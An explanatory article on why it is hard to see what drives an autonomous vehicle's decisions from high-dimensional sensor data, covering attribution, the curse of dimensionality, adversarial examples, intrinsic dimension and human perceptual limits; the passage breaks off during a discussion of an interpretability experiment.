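# Why it is hard for people to see what drives a machine's decision when its sensor data has many dimensions

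## What does it mean to see what drives a machine's decision?

Self-driving cars, drones and other autonomous machines choose their actions with machine-learning models. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of internal values, called parameters, which are adjusted until its outputs fit recorded examples. Nobody writes down the rule that the model ends up applying. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to recover some account of that rule, and much of the field's work is on finding what in the input made the model produce a particular output. On a road vehicle, the input is very large. Each separate number in it, such as the brightness of one pixel in one colour, counts as one dimension, and data is high-dimensional when every example consists of hundreds to millions of such numbers.

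### How many numbers a car takes in

The public dataset nuScenes, which the company nuTonomy recorded with two cars in Boston and Singapore, shows how much data a car's sensors can produce. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) lists six colour cameras, five radars and one lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. Each camera image has 1600 × 900 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so one round of images contains 6 × 1600 × 900 × 3 = 25.92 million numbers. The cameras record twelve rounds a second.

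The lidar adds far less. It has 32 beams with about 1,080 points each per turn, according to Scale AI's *nuScenes by Motional*, which makes 34,560 points. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues, 2026) puts the average in the actual recordings at 34,700. (The sensor's specification allows up to 1.4 million points a second, or 70,000 per turn.) With three coordinates and a reflected intensity per point, an average turn produces about 139,000 numbers. The total is half that if the sweep is treated as a grid of 32 × 1,080 cells, as in *CrossLiDAR* (2026), because each cell already fixes the beam's direction and only distance and intensity remain. For radar, *RadarGen* (2025) gives an average of roughly 208 points, and the file format documented by the self-driving software company TIER IV has 18 fields per point.

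| Sensors | Readings at one instant | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 6 cameras | 8.64 million pixels × 3 colours | 25,920,000 |
| 1 lidar | about 34,700 points × 4 values | about 139,000 |
| 5 radars | about 208 points × 18 values | about 3,700 |
| Total | | about 26.06 million |

Cameras supply more than 99 percent of these numbers, but they don't necessarily have 99 percent of the influence on a decision. Radar measures the speed of an object directly, which no single photograph does, and a few of its 3,700 numbers may matter more to a braking decision than a million pixels of sky. The dataset's images already omit some of the sky. The cameras record 1600 × 1200 pixels, and *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) explains that the dataset's makers cut off the top 300 rows as generally irrelevant to driving. No analysis of a model that uses these images can assign influence to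 those rows, because the model never receives them.

nuScenes is small by current standards. The research vehicle of Schwarzkopf and colleagues has 72.5 million pixels and an average of 906,000 lidar points per frame, or about 221 million numbers when counted the same way. A vehicle also needs memory, for example to track who reached a stop sign first. Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's AI team, estimated in his talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026) that eight cameras and 30 seconds of history amount to roughly two billion input tokens (small chunks of data that a network handles as single units). From these, the network has to produce two numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration or braking.

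### From readings to steering

According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), the dominant design for self-driving vehicles was, for more than two decades, a chain of separate modules. Perception turns sensor readings into a list of objects and their positions. Prediction estimates where those objects will go. Planning chooses a path, and control converts it into steering, throttle and brake.

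Most of the reduction in data happens in perception. An average annotated frame in nuScenes contains 7 pedestrians and 20 vehicles, and the annotators describe each one with a box of seven numbers, three for position, three for size and one for heading. A perception module that reported exactly those boxes would reduce 26 million numbers to 189. A person can check 189 numbers, at least if someone draws them as boxes on a picture.

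In a raw image, a person can point to a single pixel on the sleeve of a pedestrian at the kerb, but cannot trace it far through the perception network. The first layer multiplies the pixel's value by some weights and adds the result to those of neighbouring pixels. The next layer does the same with the sums, and after a few layers no number belongs to the sleeve alone. In the modular design, a person can lay the box that the network reports over the image and confirm that there is a pedestrian in it. But the person cannot tell by looking which pixels led the network to report the box, or whether those pixels were even inside it.

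Boxes leave out information, though. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that modules pass on abstractions that discard part of the original sensor stream, and that a perception module may do well on detection metrics that have little to do with good driving. Elluswamy gives the example of a group of chickens at the roadside. Their leg movements show whether they are about to cross, but engineers don't want to build a detector for that one cue. Such problems led to a shift, well under way by 2025, to end-to-end systems, in which training adjusts everything between the sensors and the driving output to improve the final driving behaviour. These systems still have internal structure, as Guan and colleagues stress, but training now determines what that structure contains, rather than a programmer.

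A machine's decision is much harder for people to interpret when training, rather than a programmer, determines how the machine represents its surroundings. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes early systems in which a programmer chose what to record about a vehicle, such as its type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. A newer technique from Waymo researchers instead computes an "object vector", a list of numbers whose format is learned in training. Other designs don't represent individual objects at all. SSR, an earlier planner discussed in *BEVCast* (2026), compresses a bird's-eye view of the whole scene into 16 tokens. *Towards Efficient and Effective Multi-Camera Encoding for End-to-End Driving* (2025) uses a small set of tokens to jointly encode all cameras and several moments in time, with no built-in geometry.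 Such a token has no location on any image, so it can't be shown as an overlay on the picture.

Companies differ in how much human-readable output they keep inside their driving systems. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder that combines camera, lidar and radar data in one model (sensor fusion) and outputs both ordinary objects and learned vectors. Both go to the component that generates the vehicle's path, and a separate layer then checks the path. The objects are useful for testing, because an engineer can see whether the encoder missed a cyclist. They are less useful for explaining the path, which may have depended on something in the learned vectors that none of the objects express. Tesla uses a single network from cameras to control. Elluswamy's answer to the worry about opacity is that engineers can attach probes to the network, which are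 extra outputs that reconstruct the three-dimensional scene or put reasoning into words. However, a probe that recovers a cyclist's position shows only that the position is available somewhere in the network, not that the steering depended on it.

### Three meanings of "drives"

That further question is vaguer than it sounds, and a toy example is enough to show why. Suppose a vehicle computes a braking score

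f = 3a + b

where a is the speed, in metres per second, at which it is closing in on the car ahead, and b is the number of lidar points in its path. At this moment a = 1 and b = 10, so f = 13. The vehicle brakes if the score is above a threshold. Which input drove the braking?

One possible meaning is **sensitivity**, which is how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. One more unit of a, the closing speed, adds 3 to the score and one more unit of b adds 1, so in this sense the closing speed drives the decision.

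Another is **contribution**, which is how much of this particular output each input accounts for compared with a baseline, a reference input that stands for "nothing there". If the baseline is an empty road, with a = 0 and b = 0, the closing speed accounts for 3 of the output's 13 points and the lidar points account for 10, so the answer is now the lidar points.

A third is **counterfactual dependence**, meaning whether the decision would have been different if the input had been different. Without the closing speed the score would be 10, and without the lidar points it would be 3. If the threshold is 12, removing either one cancels the braking, so the decision depended on both. If the threshold is 5, only the lidar points were necessary. If the threshold is 2, the vehicle would still have braked with either one removed, so neither was necessary on its own, although together they produced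 the decision.

None of these answers is a mistake. They answer different questions about the same two-term formula, with full knowledge of how it works.

Sensitivity also depends on the choice of units. If the closing speed is measured in kilometres per hour, the same rule becomes f = 0.83a + b, with a = 3.6. The vehicle behaves the same, but the score is now more sensitive to a unit of b than to a unit of a. Contribution doesn't change with the units, but it does depend on the baseline. With a baseline of ordinary traffic, say a = 0 and b = 9, the closing speed accounts for 3 points of the difference in score and the lidar points for only 1.

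An attribution is a set of scores for how much each feature (an input, or a quantity that someone computes from inputs) contributed to one output, though in practice researchers use the word for sensitivity scores too. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) separates the two with a linear model whose slopes are 1.05 and 10: the slopes alone measure sensitivity, and each slope times its input value measures contribution. One might hope for a single picture that shows both. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that in general there is none, and the core of the argument is a matter of counting. A linear model with D inputs has D slopes plus a constant term, so D + 1 parameters, while a map with one score per input has room for only D numbers. Many networks are patchworks of linear pieces, each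 with its own slopes and constant, so the problem carries over to them. Anyone who looks at a heat map, an attribution in the form of colour over an image, therefore has to know which of the two it shows. (How to calculate the scores for a real network is a subject of its own.)

Counterfactuals seem the most natural of the three, since people usually want to know "would it have braked anyway?" *FLEX* (2025) defines a counterfactual in the usual technical way, as the smallest change to the input that alters the output. For the toy rule with a threshold of 12, that means lowering a by 0.3 and b by 0.1. But a lidar returns a whole number of points, so it could never return 9.9. In traffic, the two inputs also change together, because a car reflects more laser pulses as it gets closer. Changing one input number while holding the rest fixed tests only the model, and the result can differ from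 what would happen if the other car's speed changed. *FLEX* adds that a counterfactual by itself does not rank the features by importance.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes attribution from cause more sharply. Most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen set of reference data, and the results are causal only under assumptions that people rarely state and that hold even more rarely. This matters in practice because Elluswamy's main worry about two billion tokens is that a network can rely on accidental correlations in them, when it should brake for a reason such as the turn signal of the vehicle in front. An attribution can describe the model accurately and still reveal that its reason for braking was a bad one.

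### One decision or the whole model

All the questions so far concerned one moment on one road. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, call an explanation of a single output local and an explanation of the whole model global. The 2017 paper on gradient-based methods uses the same two words in an unrelated sense, for sensitivity and contribution. For the toy rule, "the lidar points supplied 10 of the 13 points" is a local explanation, and the formula itself is a global one. Local explanations are hard to combine into a global one because a feature can be critical in one group of situations and irrelevant in another. For example, a network may rely on lane markings on a dry motorway but hardly use them on a snowy street.

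It also matters whether a person understands the model or only an explanation of it. Ward, in *Interpretability techniques*, calls a model "transparent" only if it is simple enough for people to understand directly. The toy rule meets this definition, but a neural network that drives a car does not. Ward contrasts transparency with methods applied to a finished model from outside. Global methods of this kind usually build a simpler model that approximates the original, so the explanation is only as good as the approximation.

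However, a formula with a simple form is not always transparent. A weighted sum of all 26 million nuScenes readings would have the same simple form as 3a + b, but a person reading one weight per second without stopping would need ten months to read them all.

### Who is looking, and for how long

So whether a model counts as understandable also depends on who is trying to understand it. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) starts from this point and distinguishes six roles: those who create a system, those who operate it, those who make decisions with its output, those affected by the decisions, those whose personal data was used in training, and those who examine the system from outside. One person can hold several roles. For example, the operator of an autonomous vehicle, who supervises it while it runs and can intervene, both receives its output and decides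 what to do about it. When these people try to see what drove a decision, the largest practical difference between them is probably how much time they have.

An accident investigator has weeks or longer to study the recordings, establish what went wrong and recommend how to avoid a repetition. This work requires local explanations, which cover a few seconds of driving. Most of these need to be counterfactual, such as whether the vehicle would have stopped if the pedestrian had worn a lighter coat. McDermid and colleagues also argue that the investigation should look beyond the model. An attribution can describe which inputs carried weight, but it cannot justify that weight, because the reasons for it lie in decisions by people who chose the training data and accepted certain errors in exchange for others.

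Engineers can spend hours studying a decision and can run the system themselves, so they can do more than inspect scores. Elluswamy describes how Tesla replays an old failure to a newer network in simulation, or changes how another vehicle moves in a recorded drive. These experiments test counterfactual dependence using whole scenes rather than single numbers. Engineers also need the global view, because a change that fixes the driving at one junction can make it worse at another.

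The operator has only seconds to understand an explanation, and at 50 kilometres per hour a car covers about 14 metres each second. The importance of the explanation depends on the level of automation and on what the person has already noticed. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2024) notes that a car which may hand control back to its driver needs transparency for that moment, while in a car that handles every situation by itself, transparency is mainly for trust and comfort. If a car slows for a pedestrian whom the supervising driver has already noticed, an explanation is redundant and may only add to the mental load, according to *Explainability in Automated Driving* (Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues, 2026). The explanation becomes critical to safety if the driver has missed the pedestrian.

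## Why does intuition about space fail with thousands of measurements?

More time would help an operator only up to a point, because people learn to read data in two or three dimensions. Someone reading a line chart expects a few samples to show the whole curve, most cases to be ordinary, similar cases to lie close together, and imperceptible changes to have small effects. With thousands of dimensions, each of these expectations can fail for a different reason.

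### Ten samples per input

An engineer can find out what a function of one input does by trying ten evenly spaced values and drawing a line through the results. With two inputs, the same resolution takes a 10 × 10 grid, and with d inputs it takes 10^d samples. The mathematician Richard Bellman encountered this growth in dynamic programming, a method for planning sequences of decisions that required calculating a value for every combination of the variables. Queen's University's *The Curse of Dimensionality* quotes his name for it, "the curse of dimensionality", from the preface of a 1956 report.

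With ten values per input, covering every combination of six inputs takes a million samples, which is easy in simulation. A car that records twelve samples a second, the camera rate in nuScenes, would need 26 years to cover ten inputs and about 19 times the age of the universe to cover 20. nuScenes has 26 million numbers per moment.

Cleverer sampling doesn't remove the problem in general. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Curse of dimension* lists numerical integration and global optimisation among the problems for which the cost of even the best possible algorithm provably grows exponentially with the dimension. Convex optimisation, where the function is shaped like a bowl, is an exception. But the search for the input on which a driving model behaves worst is a global optimisation problem, and neural networks are not generally bowl-shaped. (The proofs concern the hardest functions in a class,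 so a particular network may be easier.)

Unlike a curve on a chart, a driving model's behaviour is visible only at the recorded examples and in the cases people simulate. For everything in between, they have to assume that the model does something similar.

### Almost every example is unusual somewhere

In a cube with many dimensions, almost all of the volume lies near the surface. If the sides have length 1, a point lies more than 0.05 from the surface only if every one of its coordinates is between 0.05 and 0.95. For a random point the chance of that is 0.9 per coordinate, so in d dimensions the share of the volume within 0.05 of the surface is 1 − 0.9^d. This share is 27 percent in three dimensions, 65 percent in ten and over 99.99 percent in a hundred.

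If each coordinate is a sensor reading, a point in the layer is an example with at least one reading in its highest or lowest 5 percent. Such extremes are fairly rare for any single reading, but among 100 independent readings about ten will be that extreme at any moment, so almost no example has only ordinary readings.

This makes it hard to diagnose a machine's mistake by looking for an unusual reading, which is a natural approach. If the 26 million numbers in nuScenes were independent, a typical moment would include about 26 readings so extreme that each had a one-in-a-million chance of occurring. An engineer who searches the input after a bad decision will find strange readings, but just as many would be there before a good decision.

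### Distances become alike

People also explain decisions by resemblance. They might say a car braked because the scene was like an earlier one in which a child ran into the road. To find the most similar scene in a database, a program needs a measure of distance, usually Euclidean distance. To compute it, the program subtracts one scene's list of numbers from the other's, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root.

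Suppose every reading independently follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The squared difference between two examples on one reading averages 2, so over d readings the squared distance averages 2d, and the distance is about √(2d). The individual terms vary a lot, but in a long sum the high and low ones mostly cancel. The squared distance has a standard deviation of √(8d), so the distance has a standard deviation of about 1, however large d is. At d = 10,000 the mean distance is about 141, so distances typically differ by less than 1 percent.

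| Dimensions | Samples at ten levels per input | Share of a cube within 0.05 of its surface | Spread of distances relative to their mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 27% | 42% |
| 20 | 10^20 | 88% | 16% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 99.997% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | practically 100% | 0.7% |

A search for similar scenes looks for the nearest neighbour, the example at the smallest distance, but with many measurements even the nearest neighbour is not very near. *Lower Bounds on Performance of Metric Tree Indexing Schemes* (2008) gives figures for 10,000 random points in a 50-dimensional cube, where the median distance to the nearest point is 1.97 and the average distance between two random points is 2.87. The nearest of the 10,000 points is therefore typically more than two-thirds as far away as a random one.

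In 1999, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved a general version of this. Take a fixed number of independent data points from the same distribution, and a query point that is independent of them. Let D be the distance from the query to a data point. If, for some positive power p,

var(D^p / E[D^p]) → 0 as the dimension grows,

where E is the mean and var the variance, then for every ε > 0, however small,

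P(D_max ≤ (1 + ε) · D_min) → 1,

where D_min and D_max are the distances to the nearest and the farthest data point. The proof is short. The condition pushes D^p, divided by its mean, towards 1 for every data point. Because the number of points is fixed, the smallest and largest of these values also approach 1, and so does the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest. For the normal readings above, with p = 2, the variance in the condition is 8d/(2d)² = 2/d, which does go to zero.

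Even when the readings are correlated, the nearest and farthest points can become almost equally distant from a query as readings are added. Beyer and colleagues construct an example in which this happens even though every reading correlates with every other. It doesn't happen when all readings are copies of one another, because the points then lie on a line and each extra copy stretches all distances by the same factor. The theorem also doesn't cover a query that is sure to fall inside a tight cluster of data points, because that cluster is nearer than everything else. Beyer and colleagues also simulated a million uniformly random points to see how quickly the contrast disappears. The farthest point was on the order of ten million times as far from the query as the nearest in one dimension, but only four times as far in 20 dimensions.

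Low contrast between distances does not necessarily make their ranking wrong. In *The Curse Revisited*, Vandaele, Kang and colleagues (2021) treat each observed point as a true point plus random noise in every dimension, and ask whether the noise changes which of two candidates is nearer to a query. The noise in the comparison of squared distances grows like √d, where d is the number of dimensions. If the true difference between the squared distances grows faster than that, the right candidate almost certainly stays nearer, even when all distances look alike. If it grows more slowly, the comparison approaches a coin toss. A camera with more pixels records the same pedestrian with more of them, so the true difference can grow fast enough, whereas extra readings unrelated to the pedestrian only add noise.

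Even a correct nearest neighbour may be the wrong scene for explaining a decision. A child who covers 2,000 of an image's 1.44 million pixels hardly changes the image's distance to a picture of the same street without the child.

### Many changes too small to see

The toy braking score f = 3a + b has two inputs, and raising each by 1/255 shifts it by 0.016. A linear model for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels is the same kind of formula with 150,528 inputs. Let each input run from 0 to 1, and let m be the mean absolute weight. An ordinary image file stores 256 brightness levels per colour, so 1/255 is the smallest change that it can record. Now raise every input with a positive weight by 1/255 and lower every input with a negative weight by the same amount. All the terms push the score in one direction, and the total shift is

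150,528 × m × 1/255 ≈ 590m.

Each input contributes only m/255 on average, so the effect comes from coordinating the changes. If every input instead moves up or down by 1/255 at random, most of the contributions cancel, and with weights of equal size the typical shift is only about 1.5m. A person would see no difference between the original image and either altered one, yet the coordinated change has 388 times the effect of the random one.

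In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this arithmetic to explain adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberately chosen changes that make a model give a wrong answer, often with high confidence. They argued that linear behaviour in many dimensions was enough to cause these errors, whereas earlier speculation had blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. They used this argument to design an attack that calculates the slope of the network's error with respect to every input value, then moves each value by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the error. On photographs, a step the size of the smallest brightness difference changed a network's classification. A simple linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6 percent error rate got 99 percent wrong after a step of 0.25, which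 is visible but doesn't stop a person reading the digits.

Their experiments also show that random and coordinated changes have different effects. A digit-recognition network misclassified 89.4 percent of adversarial examples. Training it with random noise of the same size made little difference (the error rates were 86.2 and 90.4 percent for two kinds of noise), while training it on adversarial examples lowered the error rate to 17.9 percent. A model can therefore pass many tests with random noise and still be easy to fool.

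The same effect appears in the geometry of a linear classifier, which divides the input space with a flat boundary. The distance from an input x to that boundary is |w·x| / ‖w‖, where w is the list of weights and ‖w‖ is its length. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that small adversarial changes exist whenever |w·x| is much smaller than ‖w‖, and that high dimension makes this likely. If x has length 1 and points in a random direction, its distance to the boundary is typically about 1/√d, where d is the number of measurements in x. For 150,528 measurements, that is 0.26 percent of the length of x.

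It can be hard to see what drove a decision even when the model is linear. The linear model's attribution is exact and easy to calculate, but it may consist of 150,528 tiny scores, with no pixel standing out. Removing any one pixel, as in the counterfactual test, then leaves the decision unchanged, even though the pixels together determine the whole output.

### Does this explain real networks?

Deep networks are not linear, and later work has challenged the linear explanation for them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a method that finds every point along a straight line where a network switches from one linear piece to another. The networks switched more often in adversarial directions than in random ones, whereas the linear explanation assumes that an image and its adversarial version lie on the same piece. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving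 adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, add that attacks which recalculate the slopes after every small step work better than a single step, which suggests that curvature matters. These are good objections to the claim that linearity is the whole cause, but the arithmetic still applies because a network's layers add up thousands of small terms.

A different line of theory tries to show that adversarial examples are inevitable in high dimensions, whatever the model. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, restate a theorem of this type by Shafahi and colleagues. Consider images as points in a cube with sides of length 1, and a class to which the model assigns less than half of the cube. An image of that class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within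 distance ε, with a probability of at least

1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε),

where U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube. If the class were spread evenly, U would be 1, and a distance of 2 would be enough for all but about three images in ten million. The diagonal of a cube with 150,528 dimensions is 388 long, so a distance of 2 is tiny.

However, real classes are far from evenly spread. When Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues fitted boxes around the images of each class, the volume of the boxes shrank at least exponentially as the resolution rose. This makes U so large that the guaranteed probability falls below zero, so the theorem is uninformative. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly describes a related theorem about spheres as a warning about geometry rather than proof that robust image recognition is impossible. A robust classifier may exist but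 be hard for current algorithms to find.

Theory doesn't settle the question, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested it experimentally. They reduced the same images to four sizes, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, and trained 192 networks with various designs and defences. At each size, they took the most robust network and measured the smallest mean squared change per input that fooled it on 90 percent of the images it had classified correctly. From the smallest size to the largest, this change fell by a factor of about 6 for pictures of food and more than 20 for pictures made by AI image generators.

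The number of pixels rose by a factor of 39 over the same range, so the total squared change grew by a factor of roughly two to seven, even though the attack changed each pixel less on average. The cause could be the geometry of the images or the way networks process larger ones, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

### How many dimensions does real sensor data have?

The standard reply is that real data varies in far fewer ways than it has dimensions. One well-known dataset contains 698 pictures of a sculpted face, each with 4,096 pixels, but only three numbers vary between them, two for the camera's position and one for the lighting. The pictures therefore lie on a three-dimensional surface, or manifold, that curves through the 4,096-dimensional space. The data's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which it varies, is three. The manifold hypothesis is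 the belief that most natural data is like this.

Nobody knows in advance how many dimensions real recordings actually vary along, so researchers estimate the number from the distances between examples. One approach counts the examples within a radius r of a given one. When r doubles, the count doubles on a line and quadruples on a flat surface. In d dimensions, it grows like r^d. The correlation dimension uses this growth rate to estimate d. It is the most widely used estimator of this kind, according to *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026), a study of particle collisions.

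Another estimator needs only the two nearest neighbours of each example. Let r₁ and r₂ be the distances to the nearest and second nearest, and μ = r₂/r₁. Given r₂, the nearest neighbour could be anywhere inside the ball of radius r₂, and a ball with a radius x times smaller has only x^(−d) of the volume. So

P(μ > x) = x^(−d).

In three dimensions, one example in eight has a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as its nearest. In 20 dimensions, only about one in a million does. To estimate the dimension d, a program calculates the ratio of these two distances, μ, for every example and finds the d that best fits the observed ratios. Salvatore and colleagues point out that the estimate is too low when the true dimension is high, unless the number of examples grows exponentially with the dimension, so the curse of dimensionality affects this measurement too.

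The estimates don't agree well. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight methods to the face pictures, where the answer should be 3, and got values from 3.5 to 25.7. For handwritten 1s, where researchers expect 8 to 11, the values ran from 7.9 to 84.7. Most of the methods gave values much closer together than that, so "about ten" is a defensible answer for the 1s, but there is little reason to trust a single estimate.

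The intrinsic dimension of data also depends on the scale at which it is measured. A garden hose looks like a line from across the street, but up close its surface has two dimensions. At the finest scale, camera images contain sensor noise, and Rueff, Ghezal and colleagues (2026) measured its effect in *3L-D*. They filmed scale models of a city, a forest and other landscapes from identical positions, in a bright reference light and at five night-time light levels. The intrinsic dimension was between 2 and 3 in the bright light and under a full moon. It rose to about 20 under a crescent moon and to between 31 and 36 on an overcast, moonless night. The scenes were the same throughout, so the additional dimensions came from noise.

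Rueff and colleagues caution that the absolute values are less reliable than the trend. The lowest values are partly due to the set-up, because successive video frames of a model are very alike. Real traffic surely varies in more than three ways, and it may not have a single intrinsic dimension. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reviews evidence that images of different categories lie on separate manifolds with different dimensions. An empty motorway and a crowded junction probably differ in this way too.

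### What a low intrinsic dimension solves

The reply works best against the concentration of distances. Beyer and colleagues also simulated points with up to 100 coordinates that all lay on a two-dimensional plane, and the contrast between near and far stayed about as high as in ordinary two-dimensional data. This helps to explain why methods that classify an example by its nearest neighbours still work reasonably well on real data with many dimensions, which *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) contrasts with the theory. Lying near a plane helps less at night, because noise fills the unused dimensions.

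How much a low intrinsic dimension helps with coverage depends on how low it is. *Classification of Histopathology Slides with Persistent Homology Convolutions* (2025) notes that the number of samples needed to learn a manifold grows exponentially with its intrinsic dimension, so a lower dimension reduces the number needed but does not remove the exponential growth. A grid with ten levels per dimension has 1,000 points in 3 dimensions and 10^20 in 20, which is more than any fleet of cars will ever record. In a 20-dimensional cube, an outer layer only 5 percent of the cube's width thick at each face still holds 88 percent of the volume. Unusual readings do become easier to interpret, because they occur together. Glare from a low sun, for example, makes thousands of pixels extreme at once, and a person can recognise that as one event.

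Even if the data vary in only 20 ways, influence is still spread thinly over the 150,528 separate numbers the network accepts. Ordinary training examples do little to constrain the network's response to combinations of numbers that never occur in them. Salvatore and colleagues measured how large this unconstrained region is. They started from random noise, adjusted it until a standard image classifier assigned it to a chosen class with high confidence, and repeated this many times. The resulting images still looked like noise to a person, and they spread over more than 130,000 of the 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for natural images of one class.

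The larger figure is partly due to the method, since the search starts from noise that already fills every dimension and stops at the first success. It is still significant that the search succeeds so easily from arbitrary noise. Across 18 networks for smaller images, those that resisted attacks better had class regions with fewer dimensions, but this correlation doesn't establish that reducing the dimension would make a network robust. Even the most robust network had class regions with about 250 dimensions, compared with about 10 for natural images.

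Adversarial examples are not limited to these unnatural inputs. Salvatore and colleagues cite earlier work that found some on the manifold of natural images. When a pedestrian in an ordinary recording takes one step to the left, that single change in the scene alters thousands of pixels. An attribution to pixels divides the influence of that step among all of them.

A low intrinsic dimension means that a much shorter description of the scene exists, but estimating the dimension doesn't produce that description. People can name the three factors in the face pictures because whoever made the pictures varied exactly those three. For a street, an estimator might return 20 without showing whether any of the 20 dimensions matches something people have a name for, such as the distance to a cyclist.

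## How many dimensions can a person see, and what do two-dimensional maps lose?

If someone did name 20 such dimensions, the next step would be to show a person all 20 numbers. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how well people can use such displays, and their results suggest that even 20 numbers are too many to take in at once.

### How finely people read one quantity

Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, collected experiments in which people had to identify a single stimulus with nothing to compare it to. In one, listeners heard one of several tones and had to give the number assigned to it. They never confused two or three tones, but with five or more they made frequent mistakes. Miller expressed the results in bits, where b bits correspond to 2^b levels that a person can tell apart without error. The limit for pitch was 2.5 bits, or about six tones,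 even when the experimenter used 14.

Similar experiments with visual stimuli cover most of the ways in which a chart can represent a number.

| What the viewer judges | Bits | Levels told apart |
|---|---|---|
| Position along a line | 3.2 to 3.9 | 9 to 15 |
| Direction of a line | 2.8 to 3.3 | 7 to 10 |
| Hue | 3.1 | 9 |
| Length of a line | 2.6 to 3.0 | 6 to 8 |
| Area | 2.6 to 2.7 | 6 |
| Brightness | 2.3 | 5 |

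Where the table has a range, the lower value comes from a very short exposure and the higher value from a longer one. For length, the exposures were 1/40 of a second and five seconds, so viewing for 200 times as long added only about two levels.

A heat map that shows influence as brightness may use 256 shades, but a viewer looking at a single spot can only place it in one of about five classes. Comparing the spot with a legend or a neighbouring spot should help. Position is the best channel in the table, but a flat chart has only two position axes.

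People take in more information when something varies in several ways at once, but they judge each property less precisely. They could identify about 24 positions of a dot in a square, or 4.6 bits, whereas two independent judgments of position at 3.25 bits each would give 6.5. In the most ambitious experiment that Miller describes, sounds varied in six ways with five levels each, which makes 15,625 different sounds. Listeners could identify about 150 classes of them, so they learned only about 1.2 bits about each property, barely more than whether it was high or low.

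### Four chunks, four variables

Miller is better known for the idea that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory, though he suspected that the recurring seven was a coincidence. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, reviewed the later evidence and put the limit at three to five chunks, with an average of about four. A chunk is a group of items strongly associated with each other and weakly with everything else. For example, the 12 letters fbicbsibmirs form four chunks for someone who notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS.

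The limit shows up only when people can't regroup the items or rehearse them silently, so Cowan relied on experiments that prevented both. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes a later experiment of this type, in which people recalled about three chunks, whether the chunks were single words or well-learned pairs. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* reports that researchers still disagree about how to define and measure the limit. Because a chart stays on the screen, the limit matters mainly for what the reader has to remember from one panel to the next.

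A more relevant limit for reading charts is how many variables a person can relate to each other. Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) tested this limit in *How many variables can humans process?*, using bar charts of invented data on everyday topics. In a two-way interaction, the effect of one variable depends on another. For example, people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. In a three-way interaction, that difference also depends on a third variable, such as icing. Each variable had two values, so a three-way interaction took 8 bars, a four-way interaction 16 and a five-way interaction 32.

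The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience with such data. They had to complete a verbal description so that it matched the chart. To separate the effect of complexity from that of quantity, the experimenters compared one four-way interaction with two three-way interactions that had the same total number of bars. Accuracy and speed still fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions the participants did no better than chance. The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) quotes one participant as saying that "everything fell apart" on the four-way problems.

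Halford's small study used one kind of puzzle and concerns variables that people have to consider jointly. An operator can check ten independent gauges one after another, but the inputs to a driving decision often have to be considered together. Whether a gap is safe depends on the closing speed, and how much the speed matters depends on whether the road is wet. Halford warned that people who exceed the limit may switch to a simplified version of the task that leaves some things out, particularly under time pressure.

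People get around the limit by merging variables. *Planning Following Stroke* gives the example of velocity, which relates distance to time but becomes a single variable when a pointer on a dial shows it. However, the dial doesn't show how velocity depends on distance or time. A display of the time left until a collision would also merge two variables into one, but it wouldn't show whether a low reading came from a short gap or a high closing speed.

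### Two features or eight

If people can relate only about four variables, a model with two inputs should be much easier to supervise than one with eight. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), using four randomised experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. Only the presentation of the model differed, with either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and with its weights either shown or hidden.

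The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. Before seeing each prediction, people guessed what the model would predict, and those who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed best. But they didn't follow its predictions any more closely than people with the eight-feature model and no visible weights. Following them would have helped, because on ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the people who adjusted its predictions.

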